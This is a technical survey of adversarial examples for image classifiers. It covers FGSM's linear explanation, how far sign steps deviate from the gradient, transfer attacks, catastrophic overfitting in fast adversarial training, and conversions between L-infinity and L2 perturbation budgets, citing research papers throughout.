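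For logistic regression with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the model's margin is y(w·x + b), where b is a constant, and moving x to the worst corner reduces it by ε‖w‖₁. Training on that corner resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies an image confidently enough. This difference mattered in practice. Adversarial training worked with ε = 0.25, while even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was so strong that the maxout network stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

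*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) extended the calculation to any differentiable network. To first order, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images adds (ε/2)‖g‖₁ to the loss. Lyu and colleagues thought this penalty was unnatural because it does not treat all directions in the input space alike, and they preferred the L2 version.

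Two further results suggested that networks behave much like linear models. First, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near stored examples and so responds very nonlinearly, misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Second, when softmax regression also misclassified an image that Goodfellow's team had made to fool the maxout network, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for the RBF network. This fits the idea that a network learns roughly what a linear classifier would learn from the same data. The RBF network is weaker evidence that nonlinearity is a usable defence, because it generalises poorly and the deeper RBF models the team tried had high error even on their training data.

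### Where the linear estimate fails

FGSM measures the gradient once, at the original input, and then moves all the way to a corner. If the gradient changes along the way, the corner may be the wrong one. Suppose that a perturbation of two coordinates changes the loss by

δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ + 20δ₁δ₂

and that ε is 0.1. The gradient at the start is (1, −0.5), so FGSM moves to (0.1, −0.1) and expects a gain of 0.15. The product term, which is zero at the start and doesn't affect the gradient there, contributes −0.2 at that corner. The loss actually falls by 0.05. The best corner is (0.1, 0.1), where it rises by 0.25.

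Smaller steps find that corner. With steps of 0.02, the attack first goes to (0.02, −0.02) and then to (0.04, −0.04). By then the gradient has become (0.2, 0.3), so the second coordinate turns round. The first coordinate reaches its limit at the fifth step, clipping holds it there, and the attack arrives at (0.1, 0.1) after nine steps. Kurakin and colleagues presented this basic iterative method as a straightforward extension of FGSM:

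x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾)))

Here α is the step size and Clip is the same projection as in PGD. Each update is the step that raises the linear estimate of the loss most within a cube of half-width α around the current point, so the estimate only has to be accurate over that shorter distance.

The same example shows why PGD often starts from several random points. From (−0.06, −0.06), the attack would end at (−0.1, −0.1). The loss rises by only 0.15 there, but the gradient points out of the cube in both coordinates, so no small step within the cube improves on it. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, describe the best perturbation as a fixed point, meaning that the optimal step computed from the gradient at the perturbed input must lead back to that input. For the L-infinity norm, the signs of the gradient at a corner must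 match the signs of the corner's coordinates. Both (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) meet this condition, so it does not guarantee the global maximum.

Real networks show this kind of curvature. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations whose inner product with the original gradient was negative, so they would have lowered the loss under the linear estimate. They also found that perturbations correlated less with that gradient as the budget grew.

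Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested linearity more directly. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, is made up of linear pieces. Their algorithm finds every piece that a straight line in input space crosses. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along the FGSM line, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

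Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The evidence against exact linearity is strong, but the sign step doesn't require exact linearity. Two neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope, so the number of pieces is weak evidence against the sign step. The 250% figure is a more serious objection, but it combines changes in direction with changes in length. A gradient that kept its direction and grew to 3.5 times its length would also differ by 250%, and the sign step would still lead to the right corner.

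Curvature is a particular problem when training uses FGSM examples. A network can learn to resist FGSM's single step while staying vulnerable to several smaller ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. When Mehouachi and Jabari trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy against 50-step PGD collapsed partway through training.

### What later work accepts and disputes

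The first-order account works well at small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD, then attacked them all with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over 1/255. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever way it was trained. Their budget was about a sixth of the usual 8/255, which helps to reconcile this result with the curvature others found over longer distances.

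Theorists have also proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers fully connected networks of fixed depth, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covers convolutional networks with smooth activation functions. Both proofs concern Euclidean distance and use the same core argument. The output is at most a constant a in absolute value, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign.

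Up to a constant factor, the distance these proofs need is the length of the input divided by √d, or about 2% of that length for a CIFAR-10 image. The proofs also explain, through near-linearity, why a method as simple as FGSM succeeds. General arguments from high-dimensional geometry show that most inputs lie near a boundary, but *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) observes that they do not explain FGSM's success. However, Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay this close to linear after training.

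Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the claim about dimension. The attack's effect on the score w·x grows with the number of coordinates, but they argue that the score itself grows too, so the attack gains no relative advantage. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. In both cases, the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 of the range.

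The disagreement arises because the terms of w·x can either add up or cancel. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and so are their weights, so the score grows as fast as the attack's effect. With independent random weights, the terms of the score mostly cancel while those of the attack do not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the original argument by noting that standard initialisation scales weights in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so the effect of a sign step grows with √d and not with d.

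They found the same growth in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers were also regularised, more heavily than was best for accuracy, which may be why image size made no difference to them. Sign steps can have large effects in high dimension, but whether they do depends on training.

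Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Both classes have random noise in the left half of the image, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can change its output only by turning the right half visibly grey. This shows that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin attribute them instead to the boundary's tilt. A boundary can tilt in directions in which the training images hardly vary until it runs close to the data, without losing accuracy.

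Greater linearity does not make a network more vulnerable either. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones, which makes them more linear near the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also notes that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity mainly makes the attack easy to find, and the formula for the gain suggests that vulnerability depends more on the L1 norm of the gradient. A perfectly linear model with a small gradient is hard to attack, and a large gradient is dangerous whether or not the model is linear.

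This doesn't explain why training produces large gradients in directions that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* attributes them to patterns that help predict the label but that people don't use. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose instead that a network confidently assigns far too large a region of the input space to each class, so every image lies close to the region of every other class. They report that there is no consensus on the cause, and they count the fact that iterated attacks work better than single steps as evidence against the linear explanation.

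## How far does the sign step turn away from the gradient?

The loss rises fastest, per unit of Euclidean distance, along the gradient. The sign step usually points well away from that direction, and on ordinary ImageNet networks the angle between them is a little over 50 degrees. Some researchers blame this angle for weak attacks on unseen models and for a sudden collapse that can occur during adversarial training.

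### The formula for the angle

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The inner product of g and sign(g) is |g₁| + … + |g_d|, which is ‖g‖₁. If no entry of g is zero, sign(g) has d entries of size 1, so its length is √d. Therefore

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂) = √(PR1 / d), where PR1 = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

PR1 is a participation ratio that measures how many entries of the gradient are large enough to matter. If k entries have the same size and the rest are negligible, PR1 is k. Mehouachi and Jabari adapted it from a quantity physicists use to measure how many places an electron is spread over.

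For the gradient (10, 1, 1, 1) used earlier, PR1 is 13²/103, or 1.64 out of a possible 4. The cosine is 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of 50 degrees. This is why the sign step in that example gained only 0.64 times as much as the L2 step of the same Euclidean length.

The angle is zero when all gradient entries have the same absolute value. At the other extreme, when one entry is much larger in absolute value than the rest, PR1 is close to 1 and the cosine is close to 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a cosine of 0.018, or an angle of 89 degrees. The other entries must be tiny but nonzero, because FGSM does not move a coordinate with zero gradient. The cosine is always positive, so a short enough sign step always raises the loss.

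The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is the mean absolute value of the gradient's entries divided by their root mean square. If the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, this ratio tends to √(2/π), or about 0.798, as the number of entries d grows, so the angle tends to about 37 degrees. Anderson and Berg (2017) derived this limit in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* to explain why networks still work when their weights are reduced to +1 and −1. They regard 37 degrees as a small angle because two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular.

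Input gradients are less evenly spread than that. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) measured the cosine between the sign step and the gradient during iterated sign attacks on four ImageNet networks. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.63, which correspond to angles of 51 to 54 degrees and PR1 between 35% and 40% of d.

### Equal weight for tiny entries

The sign step turns away from the gradient because it ignores the size of each gradient entry. The gradients (10, 1, 1, 1) and (10, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) give the same step, although in the second case the last three coordinates barely affect the loss. Tiny entries are also unreliable, since a slight change in the image or the weights can turn 0.001 into −0.001 and flip the step in that coordinate from +ε to −ε.

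With a finite p, each entry of the best step shrinks smoothly to zero as the matching gradient entry does. If one gradient entry is a thousandth the size of another, the step along it is a thousandth as large under p = 2, a tenth as large under p = 4, and 80% as large under p = 32. Mehouachi and Jabari proved that the angle between the best step and the gradient grows steadily with p, from zero at p = 2 to the sign step's angle at infinity.

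The sign step still increases the linear approximation of the loss the most under an L-infinity budget, because moving a coordinate with a small gradient doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the loss curves, however, a full step in a coordinate where the gradient is close to zero could as easily lower the loss as raise it.

### The case against the sign in transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on one network and uses the resulting image against another. Cheng and colleagues argue that the change of direction caused by taking the sign makes such attacks inefficient, and they tested two replacements. One rescales the gradient so that each step has the same Euclidean length as a sign step. The other, the K version, scales the gradient so that its K-th smallest entry moves by the usual step size. With K set to 120,000 out of 268,203 coordinates, more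 than half move at least that far. Both versions clip the total change to the same L-infinity budget as the sign attack.

They used 1,000 images from the 2017 NIPS competition, a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. Averaged over 16 pairs of source and target networks, the success rates were as follows:

| Attack | Sign | Equal-length gradient | K version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 27.7% | 37.5% | 46.5% |
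| The same with momentum | 56.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% |

The equal-length result is the stronger evidence that direction matters, because its steps were about 10% shorter than the sign steps after clipping. The K version's steps were about 75% longer, so some of its advantage may come from larger perturbations. Momentum, which adds up gradients from earlier steps, helped far more than dropping the sign did. With momentum, the equal-length version did slightly worse than the sign version. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which by the tenth step affected 15% of coordinates with momentum and 0.8% without.

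Their theoretical argument is weaker than their measurements. It compares steps of equal Euclidean length, but the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value. If the loss were linear, ten sign steps of 1.6 levels would reach the corner of the cube where the loss is highest, and no other attack within the budget could do better. The gains must therefore come from curvature or from differences between the networks. On the source network, the sign attack already succeeded on nearly every image.

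Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, found that just deleting the sign makes transfer worse. With a budget of 8/255, ten-step attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 54.5% of ImageNet images with signs and 24.3% with raw gradients. The two papers probably disagree because they scale the gradient differently. Cheng and colleagues normalise every gradient to a fixed length, while Yang and colleagues multiply all gradients by one constant, so an image with small gradients hardly changes.

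Yang and colleagues blame clipping instead. PGD clips after every step, which discards any push beyond the limit. If the gradients push a coordinate by a total of 3ε, clipping leaves only ε, and a single push of −ε then returns the coordinate to zero. Their alternative keeps the full total of 3ε and clips only the copy passed to the network, so the coordinate stays at its limit after the same push. This raised the transfer rate to 59.4%.

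When the attacker has the target's weights, the choice matters much less. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, robust accuracy after seven steps was 43.2% with signs, 44.5% with raw gradients and 42.9% with the unclipped total. The advantage of the unclipped total shrank with more steps.

Dropping the sign also creates a numerical problem. Input gradients can be extremely small, and *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) warns that rounding errors can then change the rescaled step a great deal. Its method averages over sampled inputs to compensate. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) keep the sign, which they describe as still the de facto standard. They observed that a sign attack's success can fall sharply when it runs for more iterations, and they trace part of the problem to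 step sizes that never shrink. Shrinking the steps over time improved both stability and transfer.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single sign steps is attractive because it is fast. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares fast training methods under one protocol, PGD training took about three and a half times as long on CIFAR-10. But single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter drew attention to the problem in 2020 and proposed starting each sign step from a random point, which helps at small budgets but not reliably at large ones.

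In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and found that its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Most of the fall took only 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to zero, so the network was training against a direction unrelated to its real weaknesses.

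A weak test can miss the failure. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed. The rise came from gradient masking, in which the loss surface flattens in a way that makes short attacks less effective without making the network safer.

### Concentrated gradients as the cause

Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 network collapsed under L-infinity training but not when they trained it on L2 steps. They propose that the gradient becomes concentrated in a few coordinates during training, which lowers PR1 and turns the sign step further from the gradient, leaving a gap that a multi-step attack can exploit. PR1 did drop sharply at the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs, but they say its moderate rise beforehand and partial recovery afterwards need further study.

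The difference in budget size weakens the comparison between norms. The L-infinity budget was 8/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The L2 budget was 32/255, or 0.125, about a fourteenth as long. The same paper's results show that budget size matters even within a single norm. Plain sign-step training reached 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 and 0% with a budget of 8/255. Even the 4/255 budget allows seven times the Euclidean length of the L2 budget, so the L2 run could have been stable because its steps were small.

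They next trained with fixed values of p between 2 and infinity, all at ε = 8/255. Training with low values such as 2 and 4 never collapsed, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20% to 40%. Values of 32 and above gave better results at first, but training then collapsed. The safe limit for p also varied, and training on CIFAR-100 failed from p = 16 upwards, so they chose p separately for each image from its gradient.

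The rule has one setting, β, which is the fraction by which to reduce the angle θ between the gradient and its sign. It uses a first-order approximation:

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1) / ΔH, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The entropy gap ΔH is a second measure of unevenness. Each entry of the gradient has a share |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁, and ΔH is the plain average of the shares' negative logarithms minus their share-weighted average. For a normally distributed gradient, ΔH is ln 2, or 0.69, and the rule gives p ≈ 143 for β = 0.01, the setting for the main CIFAR-10 runs, and p ≈ 16 for β = 0.1, the setting for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With β = 0 it gives the sign step. In the *FastAT Benchmark* protocol, training with this rule took 1.02 times as long as with plain sign steps.

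On ImageNet, Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 15 epochs and measured accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The first two rows come from earlier work by de Jorge and colleagues, whose method N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the sign step:

| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign steps | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
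| Adaptive p | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

At 2/255, where none of the three methods collapses, they perform nearly equally. At 6/255, plain sign steps leave the network with an accuracy on adversarial images below 0.1%, the rate for random guessing. Its accuracy on clean images is still 48.55%, almost the same as with adaptive p.

Lowering p both turns and shortens the step, so it is harder to tell which change causes the result. At p = 16, the step for a normally distributed ImageNet gradient moves a typical coordinate by less than half of ε, which is under three levels for a budget of 6/255. Plain sign training did not collapse at either two or four levels, so shorter steps might account for part of the ImageNet result. They explain less on CIFAR-10, where p ≈ 143 shortens the step by only about 5%.

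The same researchers later ran a more controlled test under the *FastAT Benchmark* protocol. They added a random start to each attack and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs before and after the step. With this recipe, training with plain sign steps collapsed in one of three CIFAR-10 runs, while training with adaptive p collapsed in none. The other two sign-step runs reached 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 49.6% for adaptive p, so adaptive p mostly improved stability. Three runs are a small sample, however, and without the random start and penalty, adaptive p also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04. The researchers recommend a larger β there.

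### Rival explanations

An older explanation is that the loss stops being close to linear between the original image and the perturbed one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, whose accuracy was high against sign steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly near the distance where the training attack always landed, but it still made errors between the original image and that distance. They call this epsilon overfitting and prevent it by randomly varying the step size, with smaller steps when the loss is more curved.

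They also found that the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the step began to fall at batch 3,775 of one run, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. The bending therefore preceded the collapse, whereas Mehouachi and Jabari report that PR1 fell at the collapse itself, so that fall could be a consequence of the collapse.

Low PR1 alone also cannot explain catastrophic overfitting, which requires curvature. In a linear classifier, the sign step is the worst perturbation in the cube however concentrated the gradient is, so PGD cannot find a more damaging one than FGSM does. Concentration could still make curvature more harmful, because the sign step then moves far in coordinates where the starting gradient is a poor guide to how the loss will change. If so, the linearity and concentration explanations are compatible, and lowering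 p helps by reducing movement in those coordinates.

Pan looks at the weights instead of the input. Many training programs keep a running average of recent weights, and in Pan's run the network with averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current network collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to reverse the drift. Pan resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. This prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, even though the training attack still took sign steps.

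That is evidence that training can avoid collapse without replacing the sign step. But the remedy depends on extra loss terms that tie the outputs for clean and perturbed images together. It fails with plain sign-step training, where, according to Pan, a persistent bias shifts the average too. Pan's account explains why a network does not recover, but not what first makes it go wrong in the plain case. Curvature or concentration could be the cause.

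Two other accounts of the collapse describe what the network learns or forgets. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. Here the pattern would be the training perturbation, which would explain why accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy on clean ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, and calls this loss an underlying mechanism. The loss may equally be a symptom, since comparing networks before and after the collapse does not show which change came first.

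## How far does an epsilon budget let an input move in Euclidean distance?

An L-infinity budget of ε lets an input move by up to ε√d in Euclidean distance, where d is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, the maximum is 1.74, about 55 times ε. Finding one L2 radius that matches an L-infinity budget is harder, because the budget defines a cube and the radius defines a ball. For the same CIFAR-10 budget, reasonable definitions of "matching" give radii from 0.031 to 1.74.

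### The bound and its proof

Let m be the L-infinity size of a perturbation, which is its largest absolute entry. The sum δ₁² + … + δ_d² has m² as one of its terms, so it is at least m². Each of the d terms is at most m², so the sum is at most dm². Taking square roots gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

The Euclidean length equals the L-infinity size when at most one coordinate changes. It reaches the upper limit when every coordinate changes by the same absolute amount, which puts the perturbation at a corner of the cube. The distance from the centre of the cube to a corner, ε√d, is the corner displacement:

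| Dataset | d | √d | Budget | Corner displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but it lets an image move 3.5 times as far.

A perturbation at a corner of the L-infinity ball need not be malicious. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions*, point out that brightening a whole image is also an L-infinity change. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, the same distance as an FGSM perturbation with an eight-level budget.

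On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows a Euclidean displacement of 8.4 only if every pixel changes by the full 0.3. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) puts the smallest Euclidean distance between two MNIST digits at about 3.24, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 8.4 could replace some digits with different images from the dataset. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 doesn't allow that, because redrawing a digit means turning blank pixels into ink, a change of nearly 1.

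The L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 allows a change of 2.3 levels (255 × 0.5/√3,072) in every coordinate or 127 levels in a single one. It also allows eight levels in 254 coordinates, about 8% of the image. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows eight levels in all 3,072 coordinates but no more than eight in any of them, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

For Lp norms with p between 2 and infinity, Mehouachi and Jabari give the maximum Euclidean length of a perturbation as ε d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of input dimensions. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this is 0.031 for p = 2, 0.23 for p = 4 and 1.35 for p = 32. Varying p while holding ε fixed therefore also changes how far an image can move.

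Theorists use the inequality to extend results from one norm to another. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that a simplified transformer can fit its training data almost perfectly and still classify perturbed test inputs well, provided that the perturbation of each image patch is small compared with the signal. They state the theorem for L2 and extend it to other norms. A result for all L2 perturbations up to τ covers L-infinity perturbations only up to τ/√d, where d is now the number of coordinates in a patch. For a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels, this L-infinity budget is about τ/28.

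### What the pixel range allows

Every coordinate must stay between 0 and 1, so a coordinate with value x can rise by at most 1 − x and fall by at most x. At least one of these limits is always 0.5 or more, so for any budget ε up to 0.5, each coordinate can move by the full ε in at least one direction. Every image therefore has at least one reachable corner, and the corner displacement is the true maximum for all three budgets in the table.

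With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an image may be unable to move the full Euclidean distance of ε√d when epsilon is above 0.5. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image can move at most 0.5√3,072, or 27.7, however large the budget, while a black image can move 55.4 by turning white.

The sign step often falls short of the maximum because its direction depends on the gradient, regardless of how far each coordinate can move before it reaches the edge of the valid range. If a coordinate is at 3 levels and the gradient is negative, an eight-level step moves it by only 3. The effect is stronger on MNIST because most of each image is blank. Suppose that 80% of the pixels are at exactly 0 or 1 and that half of those have a gradient pointing out of the valid range. Then 40% of the pixels don't move, and a sign step of 0.3 has length 8.4 × √0.6, or about 6.5.

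When clipping to the [0, 1] range limits how far one coordinate can change, an attacker can use the rest of the budget on other coordinates under L2 but not under L-infinity, where every other coordinate already has its full ε. For example, if an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 tries to raise a single coordinate from 0.9, clipping limits the change to 0.1. The other coordinates can still change by a combined Euclidean distance of √(0.5² − 0.1²), or about 0.49, which an attack leaves unused if it clips its step and stops.

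### Scale, normalisation and resolution

The factor √d is the same on any pixel scale, as long as the L-infinity and L2 sizes are both measured on that scale. Mixing scales causes errors. An L2 budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale is 127.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. If the 0.5 were mistakenly read on the 0 to 255 scale, it would let a single coordinate change by at most half a brightness level. Some programs rescale images to run from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance relative to the 0 to 1 scale, so an unadjusted budget of 8/255 allows a change of only four brightness levels instead of eight.

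Normalisation is harder to notice. Many networks take inputs normalised by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which for ImageNet is usually 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue. Subtracting the mean doesn't change distances, but the division increases them more than fourfold. An eight-level budget, which is 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, becomes 0.137 in the red channel. If an attack still uses 0.031 after normalisation, red can change by only 1.8 levels, and the network will look far more robust than it is.

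Dividing an L-infinity budget by each channel's standard deviation converts it exactly from pixel values to normalised units. Khan and Krawczyk (2026) use this conversion in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. No single L2 radius can give an exact conversion unless the channels share one standard deviation, because the division turns the L2 ball into an ellipsoid. The ImageNet standard deviations are so similar that the distortion is about 2%. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, though, an L2 budget of 0.5 in normalised units would allow a pixel change of up to 0.05 in one channel and 0.15 in the other. Making normalisation the first layer of the network is safer, because the attack then works on ordinary pixel values.

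An L2 budget must be rescaled with image resolution to allow the same change per pixel, while an L-infinity budget stays the same. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the largest L2 displacement is 6.09 for a 224 by 224 image and 8.12 for a 299 by 299 image, the input size of Inception v3. An L2 budget of 3.0, spread evenly, gives 2.0 levels per coordinate at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 pixels a side by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block multiplies the L2 length of any perturbation by 7, so an L2 budget of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the enlarged one. Even with the rescaled budget, an attacker who works on the enlarged image has slightly more freedom, because the pixels within a block no longer have to change together.

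Khan and Krawczyk study systems that look for defects in photographs of manufactured parts. They test their defence at 8/255 under L-infinity and 64/255 under L2, which they call "comparable nominal budgets". The images are 448 by 448 pixels, so d is 602,112 and √d is 776. The L-infinity budget therefore allows a Euclidean length of 24.3. The L2 budget allows 0.25, about a hundredth as much, although its nominal value is eight times as large. Spread evenly, the L2 budget changes each coordinate by less than a tenth of a brightness level, which would be lost to rounding when the image is saved.

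The results are what such a gap would produce. On one dataset, the defended system scored 97.7% without an attack, 93.6% under L2 and 76.2% under L-infinity. (The score is the chance that the system ranks a random defective image above a random normal one.) Khan and Krawczyk rightly decline to read this as special robustness to L2 attacks. They attribute it to the L2 limit spreading the change across all pixels, but an L2 limit would let the attacker put all 64 levels on one coordinate. The spreading more likely comes from their attack, whose formula takes a sign step for every norm before projecting. The simplest explanation for the weak L2 attack is its tiny budget.

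### Several meanings of "equivalent"

The L2 radius equivalent to an L-infinity budget depends on which property the two should share. The table lists five options and, in the last row, the radius that benchmarks use.

| What the ball matches | Radius | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ball inside the cube | ε | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Volume of the cube | about 0.48ε√d | 0.84 | 2.9 |
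| Length of uniform noise in the cube | ε√(d/3) | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| First-order gain, Gaussian gradient | ε√(2d/π) | 1.39 | 4.9 |
| Smallest ball around the cube | ε√d | 1.74 | 6.1 |
| Benchmark budget | set by convention | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The norm inequality gives the largest Euclidean ball that fits inside the L-infinity cube and the smallest one that contains it. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε or less cannot have a coordinate above ε, so the ball of radius ε lies inside the cube. Any larger ball sticks out through the centres of the faces. The ball of radius ε√d contains the whole cube, and any smaller one misses the corners. These are the radii to use when converting a guarantee from one norm to the other. A model that withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to 8/255 is certain to withstand L2 perturbations only up to the same 8/255, or about 0.031.

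Adding an L1 budget improves that guarantee considerably. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p≥1*, a 2019 paper, gives the formulas.

If a CIFAR-10 model withstands L1 perturbations up to 12 and L-infinity perturbations up to 8/255, the largest L2 ball inside the two sets combined has a radius of 0.22, according to the 2019 paper's formula. A linear classifier that withstands two perturbations also withstands every point on the line between them, so the ball only has to fit inside the convex hull of the two sets (the smallest convex shape that contains both). That raises the radius to 0.61. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models* (2021) prints 0.6178 where the earlier formula gives 0.6138, both above the usual 0.5. The paper calls the same conclusion "at least plausible" for ReLU networks, which are only piecewise linear.

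**Equal volume.** The cube has volume (2ε)ᵈ, and a ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2) rᵈ / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Setting the two equal and taking the d-th root gives

r = (2ε/√π) Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) ≈ ε√(2d/(πe)) ≈ 0.48ε√d

The approximation uses Stirling's formula for the factorial, and e is 2.718. It gives 0.84 for CIFAR-10 and 2.9 for ImageNet.

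Equal volume is a poor standard for matching an L-infinity cube to a Euclidean ball, because the two shapes hardly overlap in high dimension. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius of 0.84. A random point in the cube has a Euclidean length of about 1.00, with a standard deviation of only 0.008, so it almost never falls inside that ball. A random point in the ball almost always lies outside the cube, since about 120 of its coordinates exceed 8/255 in absolute value.

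Volume is also very sensitive to the radius, because it grows as the radius to the d-th power. The ImageNet benchmark radius of 3.0 is less than 2% above the equal-volume radius, yet the ball has about 10¹²⁰⁰ times the volume of the cube. The match between 3.0 and 2.9 may well be a coincidence, since matching volumes would have given a radius of 0.84 for CIFAR-10, not the benchmark's 0.5.

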